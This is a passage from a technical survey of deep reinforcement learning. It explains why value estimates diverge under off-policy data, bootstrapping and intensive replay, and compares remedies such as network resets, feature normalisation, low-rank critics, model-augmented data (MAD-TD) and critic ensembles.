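The first part comes from evaluating each old policy on its own data and is always positive definite. The second is zero if the old policies equal the current one. It grows as their action probabilities differ more from the current policy's, and can eventually outweigh the first. A slightly outdated buffer should do no harm, because *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the key matrix stays positive definite if the data distribution is close enough to the target policy's.

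Sutton and colleagues illustrate instability with two states, side by side, and rewards that are always zero. The behaviour policy goes left or right with equal probability. The target policy always goes right, and stays in the right-hand state once it gets there. The critic has one weight and estimates the two state values as $\theta$ and $2\theta$. The key matrix has the same form for state values, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it gives

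$$K = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.45\\ 0 & 0.05\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix} K \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = -0.2$$

Suppose $\theta = 10$ and the step size is 0.1. After the usual correction for how often the two policies go right, an update from the left-hand state adds 1.6 to $\theta$, and an update from the right-hand state subtracts 0.8. The two updates happen equally often, so $\theta$ moves away from its correct value of zero. A smaller step size only slows this down. If the agent followed the target policy instead, it would spend nearly all its time in the right-hand state, where $M = 4 \times 0.1 = 0.4$, and $\theta$ would fall to zero.

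Positive definiteness is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a key matrix that fails the test signals a risk of divergence but doesn't prove it. The key matrix in this example fails because the vector $(1,2)$ gives a negative number, but whether learning diverges also depends on the features. If both states had the same feature, their estimates would always be equal, the error pattern $(1,2)$ could never arise, and $M$ would be $0.5 - 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.1$, so learning would be stable. Learning is also stable if each state has its own weight, because $M$ then equals $K$, whose eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.05. The right-hand value shrinks to zero on its own, and the left-hand value follows. Voelcker and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about deep networks, whose features change during training.

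The split also leaves out the effect of sampling states in the wrong proportions, which can cause divergence on its own. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states and only one action, where no two policies can differ.

### The deadly triad in deep networks

Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook calls the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". The growing error in the two-state game depends on all three. Shared weights make the estimated value of jumping change with the value of A, bootstrapping uses the value of jumping to update the value of A, and the data contain no jump that could correct the estimate. The original error of 4.5 can occur without function approximation, so a critic that avoids the triad can still be permanently wrong.

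To test how often deep networks diverge in practice, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used $\gamma = 0.99$, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if an estimate went beyond that limit.

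No run diverged without bound, but 61% of those with plain Q-learning showed soft divergence. The rate depended on each part of the triad:

| Change to plain Q-learning | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after ten steps instead of one | falls from 94% to 21% |
| Larger networks | rises from 53% to 67% |
| Stronger preference for replaying transitions with large errors | rises from 52% to 77% |

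The result for network size surprised van Hasselt and colleagues, who had expected larger networks to behave more like tables. Larger networks still played better. Double Q-learning uses one network to choose the action in the target and a delayed copy to evaluate it. This reduced the rate to about 10%.

Estimates often rose above a million and then returned to plausible levels. All the agents were still playing, so corrective feedback could have brought the estimates down. The networks' flexibility may also have helped, but the experiment with these agents doesn't separate the two explanations. When van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable weight to a two-state example like the one above, its values surged and then settled at zero without any new data. Agents with unrealistic values usually played worse, but a few played well with estimates around 1,000, probably because the critic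 still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

### Learning from another agent's experience

To see what happens without corrective feedback, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained agents that learned but never acted. In three tests with Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, one agent collected the data and a second learned from it using the same algorithm, an actor-critic method called DDPG. In one test, the second agent received the full buffer from a million steps of deliberately noisy training. In another, both agents trained at the same time on the same growing buffer. In the third, the second agent learned from a million transitions collected by an expert.

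In every test the second agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. Expert data did not prevent this, because the second agent soon came to prefer actions that the expert had never taken and whose values its critic overestimated. In the shared-buffer test, the second agent did worse in every trial even though both agents trained on the same data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern on Atari games, where existing algorithms trained on data from one policy did worse than that policy.

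Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) turned the shared-buffer test into a systematic experiment in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology study in which two young animals saw the same things, but only the one that controlled their movement developed adequate vision. In the "tandem" version, an active agent plays an Atari game while a passive agent trains on the same batches in the same order. Both use double Q-learning and the same architecture, but they start from different random weights. The passive agent plays only during evaluation.

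The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately, and this result held across 57 Atari games. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but agreed less on other actions. After 100 million steps, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew with training.

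Ostrovski and colleagues then varied the set-up, mostly on four games, to find the cause:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It trains towards the active agent's targets | overestimation relative to the active agent disappears, but most of the performance gap remains |
| It starts as an exact copy of a trained agent, whose frozen policy supplies new data | performance collapses in all but the easiest games |
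| It starts as a copy and learns from recorded returns, without bootstrapping | it fits the data well, but performance still collapses |
| It makes more updates on the same data | performance gets worse |
| The active agent takes more random actions | the gap shrinks |
| It shares all layers with the active agent and trains only the last one | it performs about as well as the active agent |
| 10–20% of its training data come from its own play | the gap shrinks substantially |
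| Half of its training data come from its own play | the gap disappears |

In the most informative of these tests, the critic learned from recorded returns without bootstrapping, so its estimates could not enter one another's targets, yet performance still collapsed. Ostrovski and colleagues repeated the test with a freshly initialised network, in case the copied weights were a poor starting point, and that network never played better than chance. They conclude that the failure occurs mainly because a flexible network extrapolates from data that rarely include actions other than the usual one, and that bootstrapping amplifies it.

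In the two-state game, an agent with a perfect value for A would still jump at B if it overestimated the value of jumping there. In a longer game, that one bad choice would take it to situations the data cover less well, where it is more likely to choose badly again. Preventing errors from spreading is therefore only part of a solution, because a wrong estimate does harm wherever the agent acts on it.

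Bootstrapping may matter more in other settings than it did here, because Double Q-learning limits overestimation and Atari agents choose from a small set of actions. DDPG lacks both advantages, and its actor searches a continuous range for the action its critic values most highly. This may be why value estimates were so inaccurate on Hopper.

### How far online agents correct themselves

Much of this failure comes from preventing the agent from acting, an artificial restriction that most agents don't face. In the tandem experiment, the active agents learned well from the same data on which their passive partners failed, and a passive agent caught up when it generated half of its training data itself. Acting corrects an overestimate best when the overrated action is easy to try, its result arrives quickly and the agent often returns to the same situation. Atari games largely meet these conditions.

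Kumar and colleagues show that acting in the environment does not always correct a wrong value estimate, because visiting a state cannot fix an error that comes from another state's estimate. Their example is a tree with seven states and rewards only at its four ends. Every episode passes through the root but reaches only one end, so the root is updated far more often than any of the states that determine its value. As a result, it is trained repeatedly on values that are still wrong. Because the critic treats some states as alike, these updates can also make correct estimates for other states wrong.

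The DisCor paper proves that, for one family of problems with $2^H$ states, Q-learning on the data it collects needs a number of training rounds that grows at least as fast as $\gamma^{-H}$. This holds even if the critic can represent the correct values almost perfectly and every transition is available. The size of $\gamma^{-H}$ depends heavily on the discount factor. For $H = 100$, it is about 38,000 with $\gamma = 0.9$ but less than 3 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The paper's experiments on small problems are more persuasive. Even when every transition was supplied, the error relative to the true optimal values rose for long periods, and during those periods it tended to rise most in the states the agent visited most. To reduce this error, DisCor gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong.

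Trying an action can also cause damage. If a walking robot's critic overrates a long stride, the robot may have to fall over before the estimate is corrected. An agent that learns from hospital records cannot try treatments at all, so researchers have developed conservative methods that keep value estimates low for actions the data does not support. A safety filter can also prevent an agent from testing its estimates. If a filter blocked every jump at B, the agent would never be hurt by jumping, but its critic would still value A at 4.5, which might lead the agent to A from other states. Even after a value is corrected, later training on other data can shift it again, an effect called churn.

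Finally, the agent has to correct the error as fast as it spreads. In the two-state game with shared weights, the error grows by 8% with each round of training. If the agent trains once per action, it can try the jump before the error has grown much. The walking robot described earlier made 20 critic updates between actions, and at the same rate of growth an error would become 4.7 times as large before the robot could move again.

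## Why more training on the same data can make values worse

Making more updates per step can help an agent learn more from its experience, and the walking robot described earlier learned quickly this way. On many simulated tasks, however, it makes agents worse, and some never learn at all. With one update per step and batches of 256, an agent replays 256 old transitions for each new one it records. With 20 updates it replays 5,120, so it can fit its critic to the recorded rewards much more closely before it acts again. *R2R2* (2026), which proposes a method for intensive replay, notes that standard algorithms usually keep the UTD ratio at 1 to avoid overfitting, although recent ones favour ratios near 20.

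Researchers have proposed four main explanations:

| Explanation | Premises | Expected sign |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy bias | The agent replays its earliest data most often and overfits them. It then acts badly and collects poor data, which slows its recovery. | A new network learns well from the same buffer |
| Overfitting | Repeated updates fit the critic to the recorded transitions. The fit does not carry over to new transitions from the same source. | Low error on training data, high error on held-out data |
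| Value divergence | The critic overrates untried actions, which raises the targets for recorded pairs. The optimiser amplifies the rise. | Inflated values and large errors on the training data |
| Misgeneralisation | The actor moves towards actions the buffer lacks. The critic misjudges them, and its errors enter the targets. | Higher error on current-policy actions than on held-out data |

These explanations overlap, and one failed run can show several of the signs. The choice between them matters because they suggest different remedies.

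### Early data and held-out error

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "primacy bias" for overfitting to early experience that damages later learning. Their starting point is that replay favours old data. Suppose an agent makes $\sigma$ updates per step with batches of size $B$, and samples evenly from everything it has recorded. By step $N$, it will have replayed a transition from step $t$ about this many times:

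$$\sum_{n=t}^{N}\frac{\sigma B}{n}\;\approx\;\sigma B\,\ln\frac{N}{t}$$

After 100,000 steps, a transition from step 1,000 has been sampled about $4.6\,\sigma B$ times, and one from step 50,000 about $0.7\,\sigma B$ times. Both numbers increase in proportion to the UTD ratio.

Nikishin and colleagues tested whether failing agents fail because they collect bad data. They trained Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard actor-critic algorithm that also encourages varied actions, to make a simulated four-legged body run. With nine updates per step, the agent performed poorly. They then gave its buffer to a freshly initialised copy of the same agent, whose returns rose rapidly towards the best possible level. The data were therefore good enough, and the fault lay in the trained networks. The test can't show whether that fault was overfitting or inflated values, because a new network starts with neither.

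Li and colleagues tested possible causes one at a time, mainly on a simulated fish-swimming task. They trained SAC on a successful agent's data, in the order it was recorded, and higher UTD ratios still made performance worse, so poor data collection could not be the whole cause. Shuffling the data to keep its distribution constant during training made no difference. Unseen actions were harder to rule out as a cause. On some tasks, the gap between the critic's values for the policy's actions and for the recorded actions grew with failure, but on the fish task it hardly changed as performance fell. This gap is an indirect measure because it compares two estimates with each other, not with the true value.

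Error on held-out transitions was a better guide than the other metrics Li and colleagues used to choose among UTD ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20. They ranked each choice by the return it achieved, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). On the fish task, choosing by held-out error gave an average rank of 1.36, compared with 2.2 to 2.4 for the other metrics. Across seven tasks the difference was smaller, at 1.61 compared with 1.70 to 1.82. This is modest support for the view that held-out error is the main cause of poor performance, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that unseen actions may accompany or even cause the overfitting.

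The paper proposes using the same measure to choose a regulariser during training. Several agents with different regularisers learn from a shared buffer, and the one with the lowest held-out error chooses the next actions. This often matched or beat the best single regulariser, but it requires training several agents.

Later work supports a link between repetition and overfitting. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found that overfitting grew with the UTD ratio and that smaller batches, which replay each transition less often, substantially reduced it on several tasks. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025), however, attributes overfitting more to poor bootstrapped targets than to limited data. If that is right, a high held-out error may result from bad values elsewhere.

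### The priming experiment

In an extreme test called priming, an agent trains for a long time on a tiny buffer before continuing as normal. Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC for 100,000 updates on just 100 transitions. The agent failed to recover even after collecting and training on almost a million new transitions.

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test and recorded what happened inside the agent. In a simple task where a simulated finger spins an object, SAC collected 1,000 transitions with random actions, made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without new data, and then resumed ordinary training. With a batch size of 256, the longest version replayed each transition about 25,600 times.

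The average estimated value of the recorded state-action pairs rose drastically from a reasonable level. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so no true value can exceed 100. Longer priming inflated the values more and led to lower returns early in later training. Unlike Nikishin and colleagues, Hussing and colleagues found that primed agents could still learn. Many took much longer to start because new data first had to bring the inflated values down.

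In other runs the values crashed from very high to very low. At the same time, the critic's features (the numbers its last hidden layer produces for each state-action pair) collapsed into fewer independent directions, so the critic was less able to tell pairs apart. Some of these runs recovered when contradicting data arrived, but others did not. Hussing and colleagues suggest this collapse explains the permanent failures in the original experiment.

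They suspected that the inflation began with overrated untried actions. To test this, they added a penalty during priming for the distance between the actor's choice and the recorded action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D,\;\hat a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2\big]$$

When a penalty held the actor near the recorded actions, the values still diverged, but much less. The buffer and the number of updates were unchanged, so the difference must come from the actions used in the targets. The penalty also stops the actor from choosing the actions with the highest estimates, so the test can't separate the effect of unfamiliar actions from the effect of choosing the most overestimated ones.

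*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar effect in a toy problem whose buffer covers only part of the action range. An agent with a narrow policy learned correctly because it seldom sampled actions outside that part. When the policy was broader, the critic had to evaluate actions for which it had no data, and its values diverged.

The optimiser also contributed to the divergence. Adam, the usual choice for training neural networks, sets the size of each step using running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. The average of the squared gradients grew along with the values. Hussing and colleagues then primed agents with two other optimisers. Gradient descent with momentum, which keeps only the average of the gradients, almost eliminated the divergence, while RMSProp, which keeps only the average of the squared gradients, made it worse.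 They call this evidence preliminary. It comes from networks with a smoother activation function than usual, and with the standard one, gradient descent destabilised the actor. They also found that replacing Adam can make critics learn too slowly to be useful, so this isn't a practical remedy.

### Why inflated values on recorded data matter

Overfitting alone should leave a critic accurate on its training data. In the priming experiment, the critic's values were wrong even on pairs it had trained on thousands of times. Hussing and colleagues take this as evidence that overfitting alone does not explain the collapse.

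In the two-state game described earlier, the critic overvalued a recorded move fivefold with a training loss of zero, because it had fitted a wrong target perfectly. Someone could still call that overfitting. Ordinary training on a running humanoid, with 32 updates per step, gives stronger evidence of a different problem. The critic's values for recorded state-action pairs diverged, and its loss on those pairs also became very large, whereas an overfitted critic would fit its training targets closely. The divergence also began at arbitrary times, which counts against an explanation based only on the earliest data.

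This does not refute Li and colleagues' findings, because their agents had extra protection against divergence. To keep learning stable on recorded data, Li and colleagues had normalised the features in the critic's last layer, which is closely related to the remedy Hussing and colleagues later proposed for divergence. With most of the divergence suppressed, held-out error could become the best remaining predictor of failure. The two papers probably describe different stages of the same problem, in which poor generalisation replaces divergence as the main failure once divergence is controlled.

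Voelcker and colleagues' measurements on the walking dog fit this reading, since their regularised critic avoided permanent divergence but still misjudged current-policy actions.

### Restarting the networks

The most drastic remedy is to discard the trained weights. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the agent's layers to new random weights but kept the replay buffer. For SAC, they reset every network every 200,000 steps. For an Atari agent, they reset only the last of five layers because the earlier ones had learned useful image features.

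Resets raised SAC's score across the DeepMind Control tasks from 501 to 656, averaged over the middle half of runs. A related agent that learns from camera images improved from 569 to 762. The 95% confidence intervals for SAC overlap, but its gain was largest with 32 updates per step, where resets more than doubled its performance. This is the pattern we would expect if resets repair damage from intensive replay.

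A reset agent recovers quickly because its buffer still holds everything it has seen. Emptying the buffer as well greatly hurt performance. In one run on a task with rare rewards, the original agent made no progress even though about 2% of its stored trajectories reached the goal. An agent trained with resets learned a near-optimal policy on the same task. In another task, diverged values did not return to normal after hundreds of thousands of ordinary updates, but resets corrected them.

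Resetting a network's weights is useful in practice because it removes overfitting and inflated values, and also restores a network that has lost its ability to learn. But because a reset addresses all these problems at once, a researcher cannot tell from its success which one was holding the agent back.

Resets have considerable drawbacks outside a simulator. Performance drops after each one, and a robot whose whole policy has just become random may fall or break something. The agent must also keep its old data, which may be impossible in a long deployment. Someone has to choose the reset interval, and a bad choice can make resets useless. An agent that has learned nothing valuable before a reset starts again with little to build on. On the dog tasks, Hussing and colleagues found that SAC with resets did no better than a random policy.

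### Keeping the critic's features small

Hussing and colleagues' alternative prevents the divergence instead of erasing it. A critic usually computes a list of features $x(s,a)$ and multiplies it by a final set of weights $w$. If the features grow, the values grow with them. Their method divides the features by their own length first:

$$Q(s,a)=w^\top\frac{x(s,a)}{\lVert x(s,a)\rVert_2}$$

This places every feature vector on a sphere of radius 1. Doubling all the features no longer changes the value, and no value can exceed $\lVert w\rVert_2$ in size. The critic can still learn large values when the rewards justify them, but only by making $w$ larger. The earlier layers, where exploding gradients do the most damage, no longer determine the scale of the values.

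Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, reduced divergence during priming but did not remove it. Both methods also need tuning for each task, and weight decay can keep values lower than the data support. With unit-length features, the agent started learning immediately after 100,000 priming updates, and its values settled at the right scale.

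Across 15 control tasks, agents with unit-length features and 8 updates per step did about as well on average as agents with ordinary resets and 32 updates per step. On dog tasks where SAC with resets had learned nothing, an agent with unit-length features and one update per step performed very well. These results are strong evidence that divergence causes much of the collapse, because scaling the features to unit length takes one line of code and adds neither data nor exploration.

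Performance still fell slightly as the ratio rose from 8 to 32. Resetting only the actor recovered much of the loss, so the critic cannot be the sole cause. On one hopping task, resets still did better than normalisation. The agent used the lower of two critics' estimates, which can make an agent explore too little. With a single critic, the normalised agent outperformed the one with resets, but using one critic made learning unstable in some other tasks.

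Limiting the size of a value also does not ensure that the value is correct. A critic can assign a wrong but plausible value to a stride the robot has never taken, and normalisation provides no information that could correct it.

### Limiting how the critic can change

Another approach restricts what training can do to a large critic. Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, keep each large weight matrix $W_0$ at its random starting values and train only a correction to it:

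$$W=W_0+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{m\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times n}$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can have. In one of their critic networks, a matrix has $4{,}096\times1{,}024$ entries, or about 4.2 million. At rank 96, $A$ and $B$ together have about 490,000 entries. The network still computes with the full matrix $W$, so the critic stays the same size, but the method restricts how training can change it.

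The motivating example is a chain of 15 states. A move left or right succeeds with probability 0.9, and the only reward comes from reaching the right-hand end. The buffer holds 500 transitions from a policy that moves at random, and the critic has to learn the value of always moving right. The problem is small enough to calculate the true values exactly, which avoids the weaknesses of Bellman error as a measure of the critic's accuracy.

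The unrestricted critic was the most accurate when trained directly on the true values. But when the critic had to bootstrap from the buffer, so that its targets contained its own errors, the most accurate version was restricted to rank 1, the lowest possible. The chain has only 30 state-action pairs, so the buffer holds about 17 transitions for each on average. The example is therefore better evidence about bootstrapping from unbalanced data than about actions the agent has never tried.

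For larger tests, Zhuang and colleagues used two recent critic architectures, SimbaV2 and BRC, both of which already include normalisation. They compared the full critic with a pruned one, in which a random selection of weights stays at zero, and with the low-rank version. The table gives average final returns, which are comparable only within a row:

| Test | Full critic | Pruned critic | Low-rank critic |
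|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and humanoid tasks, smaller SimbaV2 | 701.1 | 607.3 | 701.3 |
| Dog and humanoid tasks, larger SimbaV2 | 719.7 | 731.2 | 777.2 |
| Dog and humanoid tasks, BRC | 625.1 | 713.4 | 755.1 |
| Simulated walking robots, SimbaV2 | 32.5 | 33.4 | 35.6 |

The restriction helped large critics but made no difference on average to the smaller one, which did worse with it on several dog tasks. Introducing it after a period of unrestricted training did not reliably improve performance. Training time and memory use stayed about the same, and the designer has to choose a rank.

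These results are weak evidence about intensive replay, because the dog and humanoid agents made only two updates per step. Lower held-out error also did not always go with higher return. The low-rank critic had the highest return on both a running dog and a robot walking on rough ground, but it had the lowest held-out error only on the dog.

By contrast, *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* found that larger critics could use larger batches before overfitting set in. Both findings could hold if greater capacity improves the targets and unrestricted updates make them worse. That would explain why the low-rank method, which keeps the large network, helped most when the critic was large.

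### Adding a few predicted transitions

None of these remedies supplies the missing information, which is what would happen if the agent took its current action in an old state. Voelcker and colleagues designed MAD-TD (Model-Augmented Data for Temporal Difference learning) to provide an estimate of it. The agent learns a model that predicts the reward and the next state from a state and an action. For each critic update, it then follows these steps:

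1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions from the buffer.
2. In 5% of them, keep the state $s$ but replace the recorded action with the one the current policy would choose, $\pi(s)$.
3. Use the model to predict the reward $\hat r$ and next state $\hat s'$ that would follow.
4. Train the critic on the real and predicted transitions together.

Written with a squared error for simplicity, and with $\alpha=0.05$, the loss is

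$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_\phi(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_{\bar\phi}(s',\pi(s'))\big)^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_\phi(s,\pi(s))-\hat r-\gamma Q_{\bar\phi}(\hat s',\pi(\hat s'))\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second trains the critic on the current policy's actions in recorded states. In the earlier crouch example, the critic could now learn what the new policy's action there would probably lead to.

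This replaces the critic's estimate with the model's prediction, so it helps only if the model is more reliable. Voelcker and colleagues give two reasons to expect that. Training pushes the actor towards actions the critic overrates, but does not push it as directly towards the model's errors. The critic is also most likely to diverge early in training, when the replay buffer covers few states and actions, and at that stage a slightly wrong but stable value does less harm than one that keeps growing.

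Performance fell when a much larger share of the training data came from the model's predictions, which suggests that the agent had begun to exploit the model's mistakes. Performance also fell steadily as the model got smaller, though even a model with 64 hidden units helped somewhat. To keep training stable, Voelcker and colleagues updated the model only once per step and applied the higher ratio only to the actor and critic.

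The MAD-TD experiments covered the dog and humanoid tasks, with ten runs per task. Without predicted transitions, raising the update-to-data (UTD) ratio left returns on the dog tasks flat or reduced them. With 5% predicted transitions, returns rose or stayed stable, and the early overestimation disappeared on all the dog and humanoid tasks.

In these tests, MAD-TD mainly stopped extra updates from doing harm. Once the values were stable, extra updates brought only a limited gain, except on the hardest task, the running dog, although the original hope was that they would extract much more from the same data.

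A comparison by Voelcker and colleagues supports the explanation that the critic lacked data on the current policy's actions. When they generated the same amount of predicted data with random actions instead, performance fell to about the level of an agent without predicted data. The model and the 5% share of predicted data were unchanged, so the benefit must have come from the choice of actions. This is the best evidence that misgeneralisation is a cause of the collapse.

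A second experiment used SynthER, which fills the buffer with artificial transitions resembling the recorded ones. SynthER beat a random policy only on the humanoid standing and walking tasks, and its values diverged on every task it failed to learn. This comparison is weaker because SynthER differs from MAD-TD in other ways, but it suggests that more data of the same kind is not enough.

### MAD-TD against resets

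If resets work mainly by removing bad values, an agent with good values should not need them. Adding resets to MAD-TD barely improved its results on the dog and humanoid tasks. BRO, a strong method that combines a large, heavily regularised critic with optimistic exploration and resets, became unreliable when Voelcker and colleagues removed its resets.

The full MAD-TD agent also uses its model to improve each action just before taking it, which complicates this result. In additional tests on a wider set of tasks, resets could still help when this planning step was off, but with it on they brought no significant benefit except on a pendulum task. Planning, rather than better critic training, may therefore explain part of MAD-TD's independence from resets.

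Overall, MAD-TD did about as well as BRO with resets, or better. Its lead was clearest after a million steps when the agent held each action for two simulator steps. Voelcker and colleagues had developed MAD-TD in that setting, whereas BRO's designers had tested it only with a new action at every step, so tuning may explain some of the lead. With a new action at every step, the final returns were close, and MAD-TD fell behind on the dog-trotting task.

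MAD-TD still learned more steadily in that setting, with lower average regret. Regret is the gap between an agent's return and the best return any of the methods achieved, here averaged over all of training. It may matter more than the final score for an agent that has to keep working as it learns, since every reset reduces the agent's performance somewhat.

BRO did better than MAD-TD on some simpler tasks, perhaps because MAD-TD's networks are larger than those tasks need. MAD-TD also learned slowly in robot-arm tasks where the agent rarely finds a reward, since accurate values for current actions don't help much until the agent discovers actions that lead to one.

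### When predicted data make learning worse

Other agents have failed badly with model-generated data. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) studied Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), a widely used method that adds a learned model to SAC. About 95% of MBPO's training data are the model's predictions, and it makes 20 updates per step. It clearly beat SAC on six OpenAI Gym tasks. On 15 DeepMind Control tasks, which use the same physics engine, it usually did worse than SAC, and on six of them it never improved on a random policy. A second method, built on a different algorithm, showed the same pattern.

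Even a minimal share of predictions severely reduced MBPO's performance on a task in which a humanoid has to stand up, whereas 5% had helped MAD-TD on humanoid tasks. MBPO's poor performance is therefore not explained by its large share of predictions. Model error does not fully explain it either. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the learned model with the true simulator on six tasks, MBPO still failed to learn faster than SAC on four of them. Its high UTD ratio may be partly responsible, because intensive training can harm a critic even when the predictions are exact.

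Resets allowed MBPO to learn both tasks with a four-legged body and to make some progress with a walking humanoid, but it still could not learn the other tasks. SAC with the same resets did better.

In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) later traced much of the failure to two details of how MBPO trains its model. The model learns to predict the next state and the reward together, and in the failing tasks the two had very different scales. On the standing humanoid, the model learned the reward poorly and predicted rewards near zero. Most of the critic's training data came from these predictions, so it estimated low returns for everything the humanoid did. An agent seldom corrects this kind of underestimate by acting in the environment.

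MBPO also predicts the change in state instead of the next state. This usually makes learning easier, but here it made the predictions much more uncertain. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil put every prediction target on a common scale and had the model predict the next state directly. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed, and it kept its advantage on Gym. Neither change was enough alone. Methods that discard or penalise uncertain predictions had failed in the same way until the same changes were made to them.

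The repair shows that several failures blamed on model-generated data came from training the model improperly. It does not explain why MBPO struggled even with a perfect simulator, and two hopping tasks remained unsolved. Designers of a new robot would therefore have to check the model's predicted rewards and next states before using it to train the critic. Even a good model gives MAD-TD's critic limited help, because every predicted transition starts from a recorded state. The critic can learn about a new stride from a familiar posture, but not from a posture on a steep slope that was never recorded.

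## Using several critics to detect and limit error

A single critic gives one value estimate for each state-action pair, with no indication of how well the data support it. An ensemble, a group of critics trained side by side, can give a rough indication through the spread of its estimates. If ten critics value a familiar stride at between 49 and 51 and an untried stride at between 20 and 90, the estimates for the untried stride deserve less trust. An agent can use this spread to flag unfamiliar situations, or lower its training targets where the spread is wide.

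### Why critics differ away from the data

The critics usually share an architecture and a replay buffer, and differ only in their random starting weights. Training moves all their predictions towards the targets for state-action pairs in the buffer. Other pairs have no targets, so the critics' initial differences partly remain there.

For very wide networks, a standard result makes this exact. Let $X$ be the recorded pairs, $y$ their targets, which stay fixed for now, and $Q_i^0$ the output of critic $i$ before training. After training, its estimate at any pair $x$ is

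$$Q_i(x) = \underbrace{C(x)\,y}_{\text{same for every critic}} + \underbrace{Q_i^0(x) - C(x)\,Q_i^0(X)}_{\text{left over from the random start}}, \qquad C(x) = k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}$$

Here $k$ is the neural tangent kernel described earlier, and $C(x)$ is how much the estimate at $x$ changes per unit change in a recorded target. The leftover part is zero at a recorded pair, so the critics agree there, and it tends to grow as $x$ becomes less similar to the data.

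The leftover part contains no rewards, so the spread between the critics reflects how unfamiliar a state-action pair is to this kind of network, which is only indirectly related to the error in the estimate. The first term is the network's extrapolation from the data. Any error in that extrapolation is the same in every critic, so adding critics will not reveal it.

### Two ways to lower a target

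The simplest pessimistic target uses the lowest of $N$ estimates:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i(s',a')$$

The alternative subtracts a multiple $\beta$ of the spread from the average:

$$y = r + \gamma\left[\bar Q(s',a') - \beta\,\sigma(s',a')\right]$$

where $\bar Q$ is the mean of the critics' estimates and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A designer chooses $\beta$ directly in the second version. In the first, the number of critics determines the strength of the penalty, together with how closely their errors agree. For Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected minimum lies this far below the true value:

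| Critics | Independent errors | Pairwise correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.79 |

If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.9, we can treat each error as a shared part with variance 0.9 plus an individual part with variance 0.1. Only the individual parts differ between critics. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, so ten critics give a reduction of $1.54 \times 0.32 \approx 0.49$.

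Suppose every critic also overestimates the action's value by 5. The minimum of these ten correlated critics is still about 4.5 too high. Subtracting $\beta$ times the spread does little better, because $\beta$ would have to be about 16 to remove an error of 5 when the spread is 0.32. A multiplier that large would make well-founded estimates far too low wherever the critics differed slightly.

Pessimism also accumulates through bootstrapping. If the critics had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 at every state-action pair, taking the minimum of two critics would lower each target by $0.56\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, values would settle about $0.56 \times 0.99/0.01 \approx 56$ too low. The spread between critics should be much smaller on well-covered data, but even a small penalty at each step can add up and make an agent avoid good actions.

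### From two critics to several hundred

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced the two-critic minimum in 2018 to counter overestimation from noisy estimates. They called it clipped double Q-learning and made it part of TD3, the algorithm that Voelcker and colleagues later used on the simulated dog. TD3 outperformed earlier methods on every OpenAI Gym task in its original tests. The two-critic minimum became standard in actor-critic learning, but two critics are too few to measure uncertainty precisely.

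In 2021, Chen, Wang and colleagues increased the number of critics to ten in Randomized Ensembled Double Q-learning (REDQ). For each target, REDQ draws two of the ten at random and takes the lower estimate, so on average its targets are no more pessimistic than with two critics. The actor maximises the mean of all ten estimates. This design made 20 updates per environment step workable, and on Gym's simulated robots REDQ learned about as fast as MBPO, or faster, without a model of the environment.

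Offline learning needs more pessimism because the agent cannot try the actions it overrates. An, Moon and colleagues proposed SAC-N, which takes the minimum over $N$ critics instead of SAC's two. It needed as many as 500 critics on some Hopper datasets. They argued that it needed so many because the critics' estimates often rise and fall together as the action changes, so they differ little even for unfamiliar actions.

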